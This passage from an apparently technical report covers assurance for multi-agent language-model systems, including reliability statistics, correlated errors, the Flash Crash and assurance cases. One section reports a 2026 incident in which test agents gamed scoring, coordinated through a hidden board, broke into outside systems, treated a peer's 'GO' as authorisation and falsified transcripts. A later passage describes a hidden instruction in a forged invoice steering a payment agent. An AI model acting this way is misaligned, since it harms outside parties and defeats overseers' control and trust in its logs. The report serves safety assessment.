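The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a rate of one in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 claims. Failures in the record make it longer:

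| Failures in the record | Claims needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Days at 5,000 claims a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 6 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 12.6 |

To pass reliably, a system needs a true failure rate well below the maximum allowed. If its true rate is one failure in 30,000 claims, a third of that maximum, it has only a 37% chance of handling 30,000 claims without a failure.

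An insurer that restarts the count after each failure without changing anything else will eventually get its clean run by luck. A system that fails on exactly one claim in 10,000 needs 190,000 claims on average to produce 30,000 clean ones in a row, which takes 38 days. An assessor should therefore ask for the whole record, including everything before the clean run.

Only claims that could have triggered the failure count as trials. If one claim in 1,000 enters the payment queue twice, six days of operation will include about 30 duplicates. If the system blocks all 30, this shows only that fewer than about one duplicate in ten gets through.

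Claims are also rarely independent. After a storm, thousands describe the same wind damage in the same streets, and an agent that handles one correctly will probably handle the rest correctly. A common approximation from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each cluster and r is the correlation within it. With clusters of 100 claims and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 claims count as about 2,750 independent ones, enough to support a rate of one in 900. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how an assessor can include doubt about independence in the calculation.

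### The limits that two papers set out in 1993

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how long software is likely to keep working after a clean record. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, they showed that after a failure-free period t₀, the chance of lasting a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The software therefore has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. After six days without a failure, the insurer has a 50% chance of six more, but only a 1 in 16 chance of another 90.

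In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to gather this kind of evidence for aircraft. If a flight-control program is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

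The insurer's target of one in 10,000 claims is far easier to demonstrate, and at full volume the insurer can gather the evidence within a week. The target for warehouse robots is closer to the aircraft's in difficulty. To show a rate below one serious collision in 10 million robot-hours, a fleet of 100 robots would need 30 million robot-hours without a serious collision, or 34 years of continuous operation.

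Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the limit, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from the testing of a command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Better statistical models would not help, because the record contains too little information. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

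Bishop, a software safety researcher at City University London, argues that an assessor can reach a stronger conclusion about safety by giving credit for safeguards outside the software and for engineers correcting faults that show up in use. If the insurer recovers the money from four in five double payments, a failure rate of one in 2,000 produces a loss on only one claim in 10,000, and 6,000 clean claims are enough to support that loss rate. The insurer also needs evidence for the recovery rate. Credit for fixing faults is harder to justify when a supplier replaces the model every quarter, because each replacement can bring in new faults.

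### What survives a change of model

Even a small repair damages the record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards. A new language model is a much larger change than a fix. If the insurer restarts the count with every model, the longest record it can have is one quarter's claims:

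| Claims a day | Claims per model | Lowest failure rate a clean quarter can support |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,500 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 5,000 | 450,000 | 1 in 150,000 |

The insurer reaches these figures only on the last day of the quarter, just before the supplier replaces the model. Supporting a rate of one in a million would take a clean record of 600 days at full volume, and no model stays in use that long.

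Throwing everything away seems too strict, though. Ordinary software enforces the reservations that prevent double payments, and its record continues as long as the new model doesn't send it new kinds of request. The supplier's history also counts for something. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. For an observer who started with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is

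(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After 12 good models in a row, the chance that the thirteenth is good is 13/14, or about 93%. They think such figures are probably optimistic, because the new model may differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

Bayesian methods let an assessor combine this kind of belief with a new record. They usually require a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, and few people have beliefs that precise. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the worst distribution compatible with those beliefs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes earlier work that applied this method to two situations the insurer faces, one where a system replaces an older one and one where a system moves to a new environment.

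Suppose the assessor is willing to say only that, with probability θ, the new model fails on at most one claim in 100,000 (call this rate ε). The insurer has to show a rate of at most one in 10,000 (p). In the worst case, a good model is only just good, with rate ε, and a bad one is only just bad, with a rate barely above p, since a model like that is the hardest to expose. After n clean claims, the assessor's confidence that the model meets the requirement is then at least

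θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Taking θ from the supplier's history shows how much of the count the insurer can save:

| Earlier models, all with a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 | θ | Clean claims needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32,700 |
| 3 | 80% | 17,300 |
| 8 | 90% | 8,300 |
| 12 | 93% | 4,200 |

So three years of good models could cut the wait after a replacement from six days to one. For an insurer with 50 claims a day, the wait would fall from 600 days to 84, which fits within a quarter. But that insurer could not have shown that its earlier models met the stricter standard, which takes 300,000 clean claims per model. It would have to use evidence from a larger insurer with a similar system.

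The 50% figure in the first row is generous, because an assessor with no history has no real grounds for it. If θ is zero, the formula gives zero however long the clean record is. More recently, Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the worst-case probability that software will keep operating without failure, which is closer to what an insurer wants to know.

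All these methods assume that the failure rate stays constant between changes. Butler and Finelli warn that a rate that varies over time requires even more testing, because the tester has to estimate it separately for each point in time. Suppose the insurer's agents make a wrong payment on one claim in a million for 80 days, and bad precedents in the shared memory then raise the rate to one in 2,000. The 400,000 claims handled in those 80 days have a 67% chance of all being clean. If they are, the insurer would conclude that the rate is below one in 130,000, but from the next day its agents would make two or three wrong payments a day.

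### Why extra checkers add less than expected

If one agent's record is too short, the insurer might try to multiply small failure rates together. Suppose three agents check every invoice and each misses 5% of the forgeries. If they err independently, all three miss the same forgery in

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

of cases, or one in 8,000. Now suppose that a fifth of each agent's misses have a shared cause, such as a type of forged letterhead that their common model cannot recognise. These make up 1% of all forgeries, and all three agents miss every one of them. The joint miss rate is then about 1%, 80 times higher than the independent figure. A fourth checker with the same weakness would barely lower it.

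Agents with nothing in common can still fail together, because some forgeries are harder to spot than others. Littlewood and Strigini explain that when one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. For example, suppose three agents don't influence each other, and each misses 1% of easy forgeries and 41% of hard ones. If one forgery in ten is hard, each agent misses 5% overall. All three miss about 0.7% of forgeries together, which is 55 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

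Experiments on conventional software found the same thing. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Testing can also easily miss the dependence between versions. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version of a program fails once in 10,000 hours, and at least two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate about 300 times too low.

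For language models, the largest measurement in this area is still the study behind the 60% figure for shared wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of multiple-choice results and a hiring task:

| Data | Models | Result when two models were both wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard, 12,032 questions | 349 | Same wrong answer 42% of the time | 13% |
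| Helm leaderboard, 14,042 questions | 71 | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% |

Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. If that trend has continued, the stronger models of late 2026 may share even more errors. In the hiring task, 20 models rated how well applicants suited a job. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Part of the difference is legitimate, since some applicants suit the job badly.

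The insurer can't use the 60% in its own calculation. That figure measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, but the insurer needs to know how often one agent's error is shared by the others. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether an invoice is forged, two agents that are both wrong always give the same answer. The insurer therefore has to measure joint misses directly, for example by sending 1,000 planted forgeries past all three agents. If the agents erred independently, probably none of the forgeries would get past all three. If a fifth of their misses had a shared cause, about ten would.

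### The Flash Crash of 2010

The clearest record of many automated systems failing together comes from the US stock market, because regulators could demand data on every trade. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, roughly 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their findings that September.

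According to their joint report, traders were already nervous when a mutual fund company started an automated program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This raised the volume without bringing in new buyers, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

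At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the contract's price began to recover. But many firms' systems for trading individual shares had paused automatically when prices moved sharply. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from the securities' earlier values, some at a cent or less and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

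As with the two booksellers, each program followed a rule that made sense on its own. Testing the selling program in a calm market would not have revealed the problem, because the trading volume it responded to came from other programs.

The regulators added controls that no single firm could have imposed. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 the exchanges began to replace this rule with price bands that prevent trades too far from the recent average price. They also tightened the market-wide halts, which now apply when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. These halts were triggered four times in March 2020. The recovery after the five-second pause is good evidence that a short stop can break a loop, although one event cannot show that prices would have kept falling without it.

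Even with this record, the cause of the crash could still be disputed. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London whom the joint report had not mentioned, with placing large orders he meant to cancel. They said this had contributed to the crash.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

The best-documented failure of language-model agents happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

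| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using such messages, and some forbidden internet access |
| July 4–8 | The agents' activity crashes the store, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
| July 8 | Agents in a new round of tests set up another message board |
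| July 10–13 | Agents break into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, which have also gained control of one of its research clusters |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident |

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for other agents in the store from which they all installed software.

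METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, which makes this emergent behaviour in the strict sense.

Most of the agents that cheated had already found the hidden data, but they had read that the scoring software would also check how they had found it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to get around this check. OpenAI's version of the software didn't include the check, so the attack served no purpose even for cheating.

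Messages from other agents also weakened individual restraint. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task did not cover attacks on outside systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. The insurer's payment copies could likewise mistake "urgent, settle today" for authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, but according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

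The failure had several common causes. Agents running on one internal research model drove most of the attack, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved. The agents also shared a software store that did not isolate its users, and they read one another's messages. An assessor should therefore treat the incident as statistically closer to one failure with 700 participants than to 700 independent failures.

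The incident lasted as long as it did partly because early evidence did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. OpenAI says they did not know about the message board, although a team had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may make the monitor look better than it is, since OpenAI improved its detection of exactly this behaviour after the incident.

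OpenAI now requires such monitoring for tests of its most capable models that use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like the trading halts, this rule stops activity before anyone knows the cause.

It is less clear how far the incident applies to a business like the insurer, because the agents ran with reduced safeguards on a task that asked them to break into software. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. Any failure rate therefore applies to the whole configuration tested, not just to the model.

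The record also has weaknesses. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts from the main week, so many that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says that any removal important to its conclusions is noted. METR did not check OpenAI's report. It found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An insurer that wants to use its logs as evidence should keep them where its agents cannot write to them.

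### Why there are so few records

No other failure involving several language-model agents has a comparable public record, partly because few such systems exist. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multi-agent systems as still in their infancy.

Another reason is that nobody collects incidents systematically. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which large AI companies' agents did something their users did not want, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. METR wants companies to track such incidents and to let outside researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The list helps in choosing which faults to test, but it gives no failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs went well. The rate would be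 about one in 23,000 if there were a million comparable runs, and about one in 23 million if there were a billion.

Public incident databases often depend on news reports. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary that refers to a news article to explain its classification. The entry records that the incident happened, but an assessor would have to read the investigations to learn why.

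In the United States, work on better records has only started. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, still lists collecting evidence and sharing incident information as future work.

### What practitioners report

Surveys can show how common these systems are and which problems people notice, without waiting for an accident. *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, a 2023 survey by Weyns and colleagues, drew 184 valid responses from practitioners in 21 countries. It covers why companies use self-adaptive systems, which problems they solve with them, and what difficulties and risks they face. Typical applications were automatic server management and cloud services that add or remove computing capacity. These are much more like the insurer's program for adding payment copies than like an assessment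 agent that learns from past claims. The survey also took place before companies began to use language-model agents widely, so it is better evidence about feedback loops than about teams of agents.

The consultations by Reid and colleagues are more recent but much smaller. They thank ten people for advice on industry practice. The two main patterns they found were internal assistants whose output a person or a program can check, and customer-facing agents with narrow tasks and strict limits. Deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding tools. When one customer-facing agent handed work to another, it usually passed on the entire original context, so there was little to misunderstand. Most of the agent start-ups they knew of also sold narrow agents, even though start-ups can usually accept more risk.

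Ten conversations can establish little. By the calculation used for clean claims, the true share of companies running coordinated agents could be as high as 26% even if none of ten randomly chosen companies ran them, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. The ten people were not a random sample either, and Reid and colleagues call their findings a snapshot of a fast-moving market in mid-2026. They had already seen one way coordination can arise without anyone planning it. Assistants that work for different employees can affect one another through the documents, calendars and code they share, and a company that has never connected two agents on purpose may not think to record how they interact.

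## Assurance cases that combine the evidence and change with the system

The insurer now has proofs, test results, monitors and an operating record, but each supports a different statement about its agents. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to one claim about the system. It also helps the insurer work out which evidence to renew when the system changes. Researchers have developed assurance cases that partly update themselves and have tried them on vehicles, a trading system and small groups of robots, but not on teams of language-model agents.

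### From a claim to its evidence

Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, traces the modern assurance case to a series of major accidents, including the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 workers. Companies then faced calls to argue why their systems were safe. Following an engineering standard isn't enough, because a company can complete every required step without showing that its product is safe.

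A case starts with a claim, a statement that can be true or false. The argument explains why a set of supporting claims makes the main claim true, and evidence such as a proof or a test result backs each supporting claim. The context states the conditions under which the claims apply, including the operating envelope. A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the case. It may suggest that a claim is false, that evidence is unreliable, or that a conclusion doesn't follow.

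Engineers often draw an assurance case as a tree. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a heating system. The claim that its software is safe depends on three others: the control function is safe, the monitoring function is safe, and the two functions are independent. Simulation supports the first claim, testing supports the second, and a formal proof supports the third. Without that proof, engineers could not rule out a single fault that disables both functions, even if each had done well in its own trials. A case for interacting agents needs many such claims about how the parts affect one another.

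### A case for the payout limit

Suppose the insurer claims that its agents never pay out more than 50,000 dollars in storm advances in any hour. The context for this claim is that at most four copies of the payment agent run at once and the bank reports every transfer immediately.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Each copy commits at most 500 dollars a minute | Proof: the payment software rejects any request above this rate |
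| Every copy stops within three minutes of the shutdown signal | Test: 300 simulated shutdowns, none of them slower |
| The signal goes out when the hour's total reaches 44,000 dollars | Monitoring: a second program compares the monitor's total with the bank's every minute |
| No advance bypasses the insurer's bank account | Operating record: staff traced all 9,000 advances of the past quarter to the account |

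The argument is the calculation behind the monitor's threshold. It shows that the copies can add at most 6,000 dollars after the signal. The conclusion depends on all four supporting claims. For instance, if the copies could commit 600 dollars a minute, the total could reach 51,200 dollars.

A sceptical reader could raise several defeaters. The general claims agent might pay by credit card and bypass the account. The simulated shutdowns might have used short claims, but a real storm claim can include 40 photographs and keep a copy busy for longer. The insurer can answer these by withdrawing the card and repeating the test with longer claims.

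A less obvious defeater is the ambiguity of the word "hour". If the monitor's total resets to zero at 11:00, the copies could pay 50,000 dollars between 10:35 and 11:00 and another 50,000 by 11:25. Every row of the table would still be true, even though the insurer had paid 100,000 dollars in 50 minutes. The monitor therefore has to keep a running total of the payments made in the past 60 minutes.

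The case also shows that the evidence doesn't fully support the claim. The proof covers every possible request, but 300 clean shutdowns show only that fewer than about one in 100 is too slow. The insurer can therefore claim only that its agents will rarely exceed the limit.

### Replacing the model in the case

When the supplier replaces the language model, the insurer can go through the same table and mark each row:

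| Supporting claim | After the new model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy's rate | Stands | The proof allows for any request a model might make |
| Three-minute shutdown | Falls | A copy finishes its current step before it stops, and the new model may take longer over a step |
| Signal at 44,000 dollars | Stands, but may no longer be enough | The monitor doesn't use the model, but the figure of 44,000 assumes a three-minute shutdown |
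| No advance bypasses the account | Falls in part | The record describes the old agents; any software that blocks other ways of paying still works |

Suppose new tests show that a shutdown can take four minutes. The copies can then add 8,000 dollars, bringing the total to as much as 52,000. The monitor still works as its row specifies, but the main claim is false. An engineer who looked only for broken components would find none, but one who followed the argument could trace the effect of the longer shutdown to the threshold, which has to be lowered to 42,000.

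The insurer can keep working while it gathers the new evidence. With a single payment copy and the old threshold, the shutdown could take up to 12 minutes without the total passing 50,000 dollars. The insurer could prepare in advance a version of the assurance case for one copy and use it for the first days of every quarter.

The insurer could also change the design so that a new model invalidates less of the case. If ordinary software cut off each copy's access to the bank three minutes after the signal, a proof could replace the 300 shutdown tests and would still hold for the next model. This works for payments, but not for every claim the insurer would like to make. A case that the agents explain policies correctly would consist mostly of tests and human reviews, and most of it would become invalid every quarter.

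### Completing the argument at runtime

People can repair the payout case by hand four times a year, but a system that reconfigures itself every few minutes needs software to do part of the repair. ENTRUST, a method by Calinescu and colleagues, leaves gaps in the argument before release and has the system fill them as it runs.

ENTRUST has seven stages, five of them before release. Engineers build formal models of the controller and the system it adjusts, leaving unknown values open. They verify the controller and write a partial argument with placeholders for the missing evidence. They then assemble the controller and install the system. In the two runtime stages, the controller measures the unknown values and chooses a configuration, and the software inserts the resulting evidence into the argument.

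One trial used a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. The vehicle had to take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travelled, while its sensors used no more than 120 joules. At 2.8 metres a second it covered 10 metres in about 3.6 seconds, so two sensors taking four measurements a second each gave it about 29 measurements. When one sensor slowed to a single measurement a second, the total fell to about 18, of which only 13 were accurate enough.

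The controller then compared 147 combinations of speed and active sensors. It switched to a faster sensor and raised the speed to 3.2 metres a second, which again gave about 28 measurements. The calculations behind this choice became the evidence for the new configuration. If the controller had found no suitable combination within two seconds, the vehicle would have stopped. The engineers had verified this fallback before release, so that part of the argument never needed new evidence.

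The other trial used a prototype of a currency broker's trading system, which chose between two suppliers for each of six services. It had to complete at least 90% of its runs and respond within five seconds on average. If it found no acceptable combination of suppliers in time, it placed no trades. Checking all 64 combinations took less than two seconds.

Checking time grew exponentially with the number of options, and Calinescu and colleagues consider their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. If each of the insurer's seven agents had four settings, there would be 4⁷ = 16,384 configurations. At 30 milliseconds each, roughly the upper limit in the trading trial, a full check would take about eight minutes. That might be fast enough if settings change daily, but it would be too slow for responding to a sudden storm.

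The larger obstacle is that the formal models would have to describe how an assessment agent reads policies. Software can measure a sensor's speed as a single number, but nobody can summarise the agent's reading in a few such numbers. ENTRUST also assumes that the controlled system and its requirements are correct. The three research groups that developed the method carried out the whole evaluation themselves, and they say more industrial evidence is needed before anyone approaches a regulator.

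Weyns and colleagues place such methods in a broader programme that they call perpetual assurances, in which people and the system keep producing evidence together for as long as the system exists. Their paper sets out requirements and a case study for comparing methods, so it is more a specification than proof that a method works. One requirement is that the argument must be up to date before the system begins any operation that the previous version did not cover. The insurer would therefore have to extend the case to cover five payment copies before running a fifth.

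Weyns and colleagues also require methods to handle several uncertainties at once. The insurer might receive a new model in the same week as a storm, and the combination of longer steps and larger claims could slow a shutdown. Testing each change separately would not show the combined delay.

### Measuring confidence and noticing drift

ENTRUST fills in evidence when a configuration changes, but confidence can also change from one second to the next. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) continuously calculated confidence that an unmanned aircraft steering itself along a runway stays within two metres of the centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images.

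Their program combines the network's estimates with the aircraft's recent movements and a check for unusual images. It calculates the probability that the aircraft is within the limit, now and over the next two seconds. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds and the aircraft can slow down or stop. The aviation company that supplied the system helped choose this figure as a compromise between safety and needless stops.

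In a flight simulator, the program helped most when conditions differed from those in the network's training. When a network trained in clear weather was tested under an overcast sky, the system's own estimates detected only 1% of the positions beyond two metres, while the program detected 99% but also rejected 20% of the safe positions. These results cover one aircraft and one task. The company took part in the work, so the evaluation has some practical grounding but is not independent.

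Asaadi and colleagues allow software to update probabilities during a mission, but prefer to revise the argument between missions because it exists mainly to convince people. This division would suit the insurer, which could track shutdown times daily and have people reconsider the argument each quarter or after a reassessment trigger.

Some changes come from the people who run the system. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) discusses practical drift, in which operators relax a safeguard to improve performance, see no accident and gradually treat the smaller margin as normal. At the insurer, staff tired of interrupted payments might raise the threshold from 44,000 to 46,000 dollars. The change would cause no problem in most storms, but in the worst one the total could reach 52,000 dollars.

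To detect drift, Denney and Pai link parts of the safety case to indicators, each with a measured quantity, a threshold and a measurement period. Their illustrative indicator allows at most one runway excursion in a million taxi operations. Such an indicator is weak on its own, because if the true rate were two in a million, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing no more than one excursion in a million operations. Indicators for individual safeguards give an earlier warning, because a safeguard can fail many times before an accident happens. The insurer would learn more from tracking the length of every shutdown than from waiting for an hour above 50,000 dollars.

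### Writing a case for a group

The aircraft case concerns a single machine. For groups, the University of York's AMLAS method is a starting point. It guides engineers through a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages, from defining the scope to deployment. In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) adapted these stages to robot swarms, where the difficulty comes from the robots' interactions. They note that existing robot standards cover individual robots but not swarm safety.

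One example is a cloakroom in which robots store and fetch jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The requirements apply to the whole group of robots. Fewer than 10% of them may stand still outside the delivery area at any time, and hard collisions must increase by less than 0.1% if a tenth of the robots lose communication. An insurer could similarly limit how many claims may wait when one of its agents fails, instead of setting requirements only for when all its agents work properly.

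One safety engineer reviewed the cloakroom requirements, and the team checked almost all of them in a simulated copy of its four-by-four-metre laboratory. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, then combined several methods. They ran 1,000 simple simulations and ten detailed ones, each 200 seconds long, and used the results in a probabilistic model checker. They also ran experiments with real robots. If one method contains an error, there is a fair chance that its results will disagree with those of another.

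The simulations used five robots, so one stationary robot is 20% of the swarm and the 10% limit allows none. In a swarm of 100, the same limit allows nine, and nine robots could block a doorway. The formal model also used averages over all the trials, which can hide the rare run in which robots gather at the fire exit. The work shows how to write requirements and an assurance argument for a group, but its evidence comes from a much smaller scale than a 10,000-guest event.

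If the members of a group belong to different companies, nobody can write the whole safety case. Diemert describes a proposal by Thomas and colleagues in which each service comes with its own section of the case, and software assembles the sections at runtime and checks that their contracts fit together. This resembles the conditional certificates for tractors and balers. The insurer would still have to trust whoever wrote a repair firm's section.

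Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the people who developed them, and their teams overlap. Ibrahim Habli of York worked on both ENTRUST and AERoS, and introduced dynamic safety cases with Denney and Pai in 2015. Calinescu and Weyns worked on both ENTRUST and perpetual assurances. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but an assessor should not treat the papers as independent confirmation of one another.

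### Cases for language-model agents

There seems to be no published assurance case for several interacting language-model agents. Companies may have private ones, since cases usually contain confidential information. Recent papers supply parts of the argument such a case would need and identify what is missing.

*Position* (2026), a paper on safeguards for language-model agents, argues that testing alone cannot provide the assurance that safety-critical uses need, because nobody can list every possible failure in advance. It also argues that no single layer of protection is enough. As evidence, it cites a 2024 benchmark in which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents averaged 68.4% on tests of their answers but only 30.4% on tests of their actions. Newer models probably do better, but the gap is a reason not to base claims about an agent's actions on evidence about its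 answers.

*Position* (2025), on responsible multi-agent systems, argues that existing safeguards are too simple because they rely on predefined rules. The payout case shows that such rules can support a narrow claim well, but they offer much less support for a claim about what agents will lead one another to believe.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. They propose describing every defence by the attack path it targets, what it observes, how it intervenes, where its trust boundary lies and how the system recovers. They identify closing attack paths and recovering from attacks as the main open problems.

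Both problems reveal gaps in the insurer's case. Suppose a forged invoice contains a hidden instruction, the intake agent writes it to the shared memory, and a payment copy acts on it. The shutdown limits the loss to 50,000 dollars in an hour, but the instruction remains in the memory, and the copies may follow it again when payments resume. A fuller case would need a claim that staff can find and remove such entries. It would also need a claim that no other route leads from an outside document to a payment, which a list of known attacks cannot establish.

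### The danger of arguing for a conclusion

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass. Leveson, the engineer behind STPA, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. A team that sets out to show that a system is safe will probably find supporting evidence, whereas a team using STPA starts by looking for ways the system could cause a loss.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The 2009 Nimrod Review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had come to treat the work largely as paperwork. An insurer that wants its new model in service before the storm season could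 similarly accept 300 clean shutdowns without asking which claims the testers had used.

One response is to have someone with no stake in the release challenge the case. Diemert describes a German rail project, safe.trAIn, in which automated tests keep the case up to date and an independent assessor examines each version, concentrating on the latest changes. Focusing on the changes saves effort, but the assessor still has to trace each one through the rest of the argument, because a change can invalidate parts that stayed the same. The insurer's threshold, for example, is wrong after the new model arrives because nobody has updated it.

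Another reply is to require that the assurance case itself include defeaters. One practitioner told Diemert that the method had revealed about 25 problems the organisation had not seen before, which is encouraging but is only one person's account. Practitioners disagreed about whether to keep a defeater in the case after resolving it, because outsiders may read it as an admission of weakness. There is also no clear rule for when to stop looking for defeaters.

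Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 combines defeaters with a stricter test of evidence. The test compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose an acceptable system shuts down too slowly once in 10,000 times, and an unacceptable one 2% of the time. The acceptable system has a 97% chance of completing 300 shutdowns with none too slow, and the unacceptable one about 0.2%, so this result is roughly 400 times as likely if the system is acceptable. Now suppose a manager signs off 98% of good systems and 90% of bad ones. A signature is then only 1.09 times as likely for a good system, so it is almost worthless as evidence.

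This method discourages assessors from collecting any favourable evidence they can find, but someone still has to estimate the probabilities. According to Diemert, Assurance 2.0 also doesn't appear to include unresolved defeaters when it calculates overall confidence. A case with several open doubts could therefore receive the same confidence figure as a case with none.

Assessors could test reviewers of an assurance case by planting mistakes in a copy of it, such as an incorrect threshold of 46,000 dollars, as they could with the people who approve agents' plans. Language models might make repeated reviews cheaper. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) turns review criteria into rules and instructions for a language model, but recommends keeping a person involved.

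### How practitioners judge confidence

Diemert interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases in industries such as cars, aviation and rail. All 19 had relied on some form of review by colleagues or other experts. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. At most two had used a method that calculates confidence as a number, although most of the others knew of such methods.

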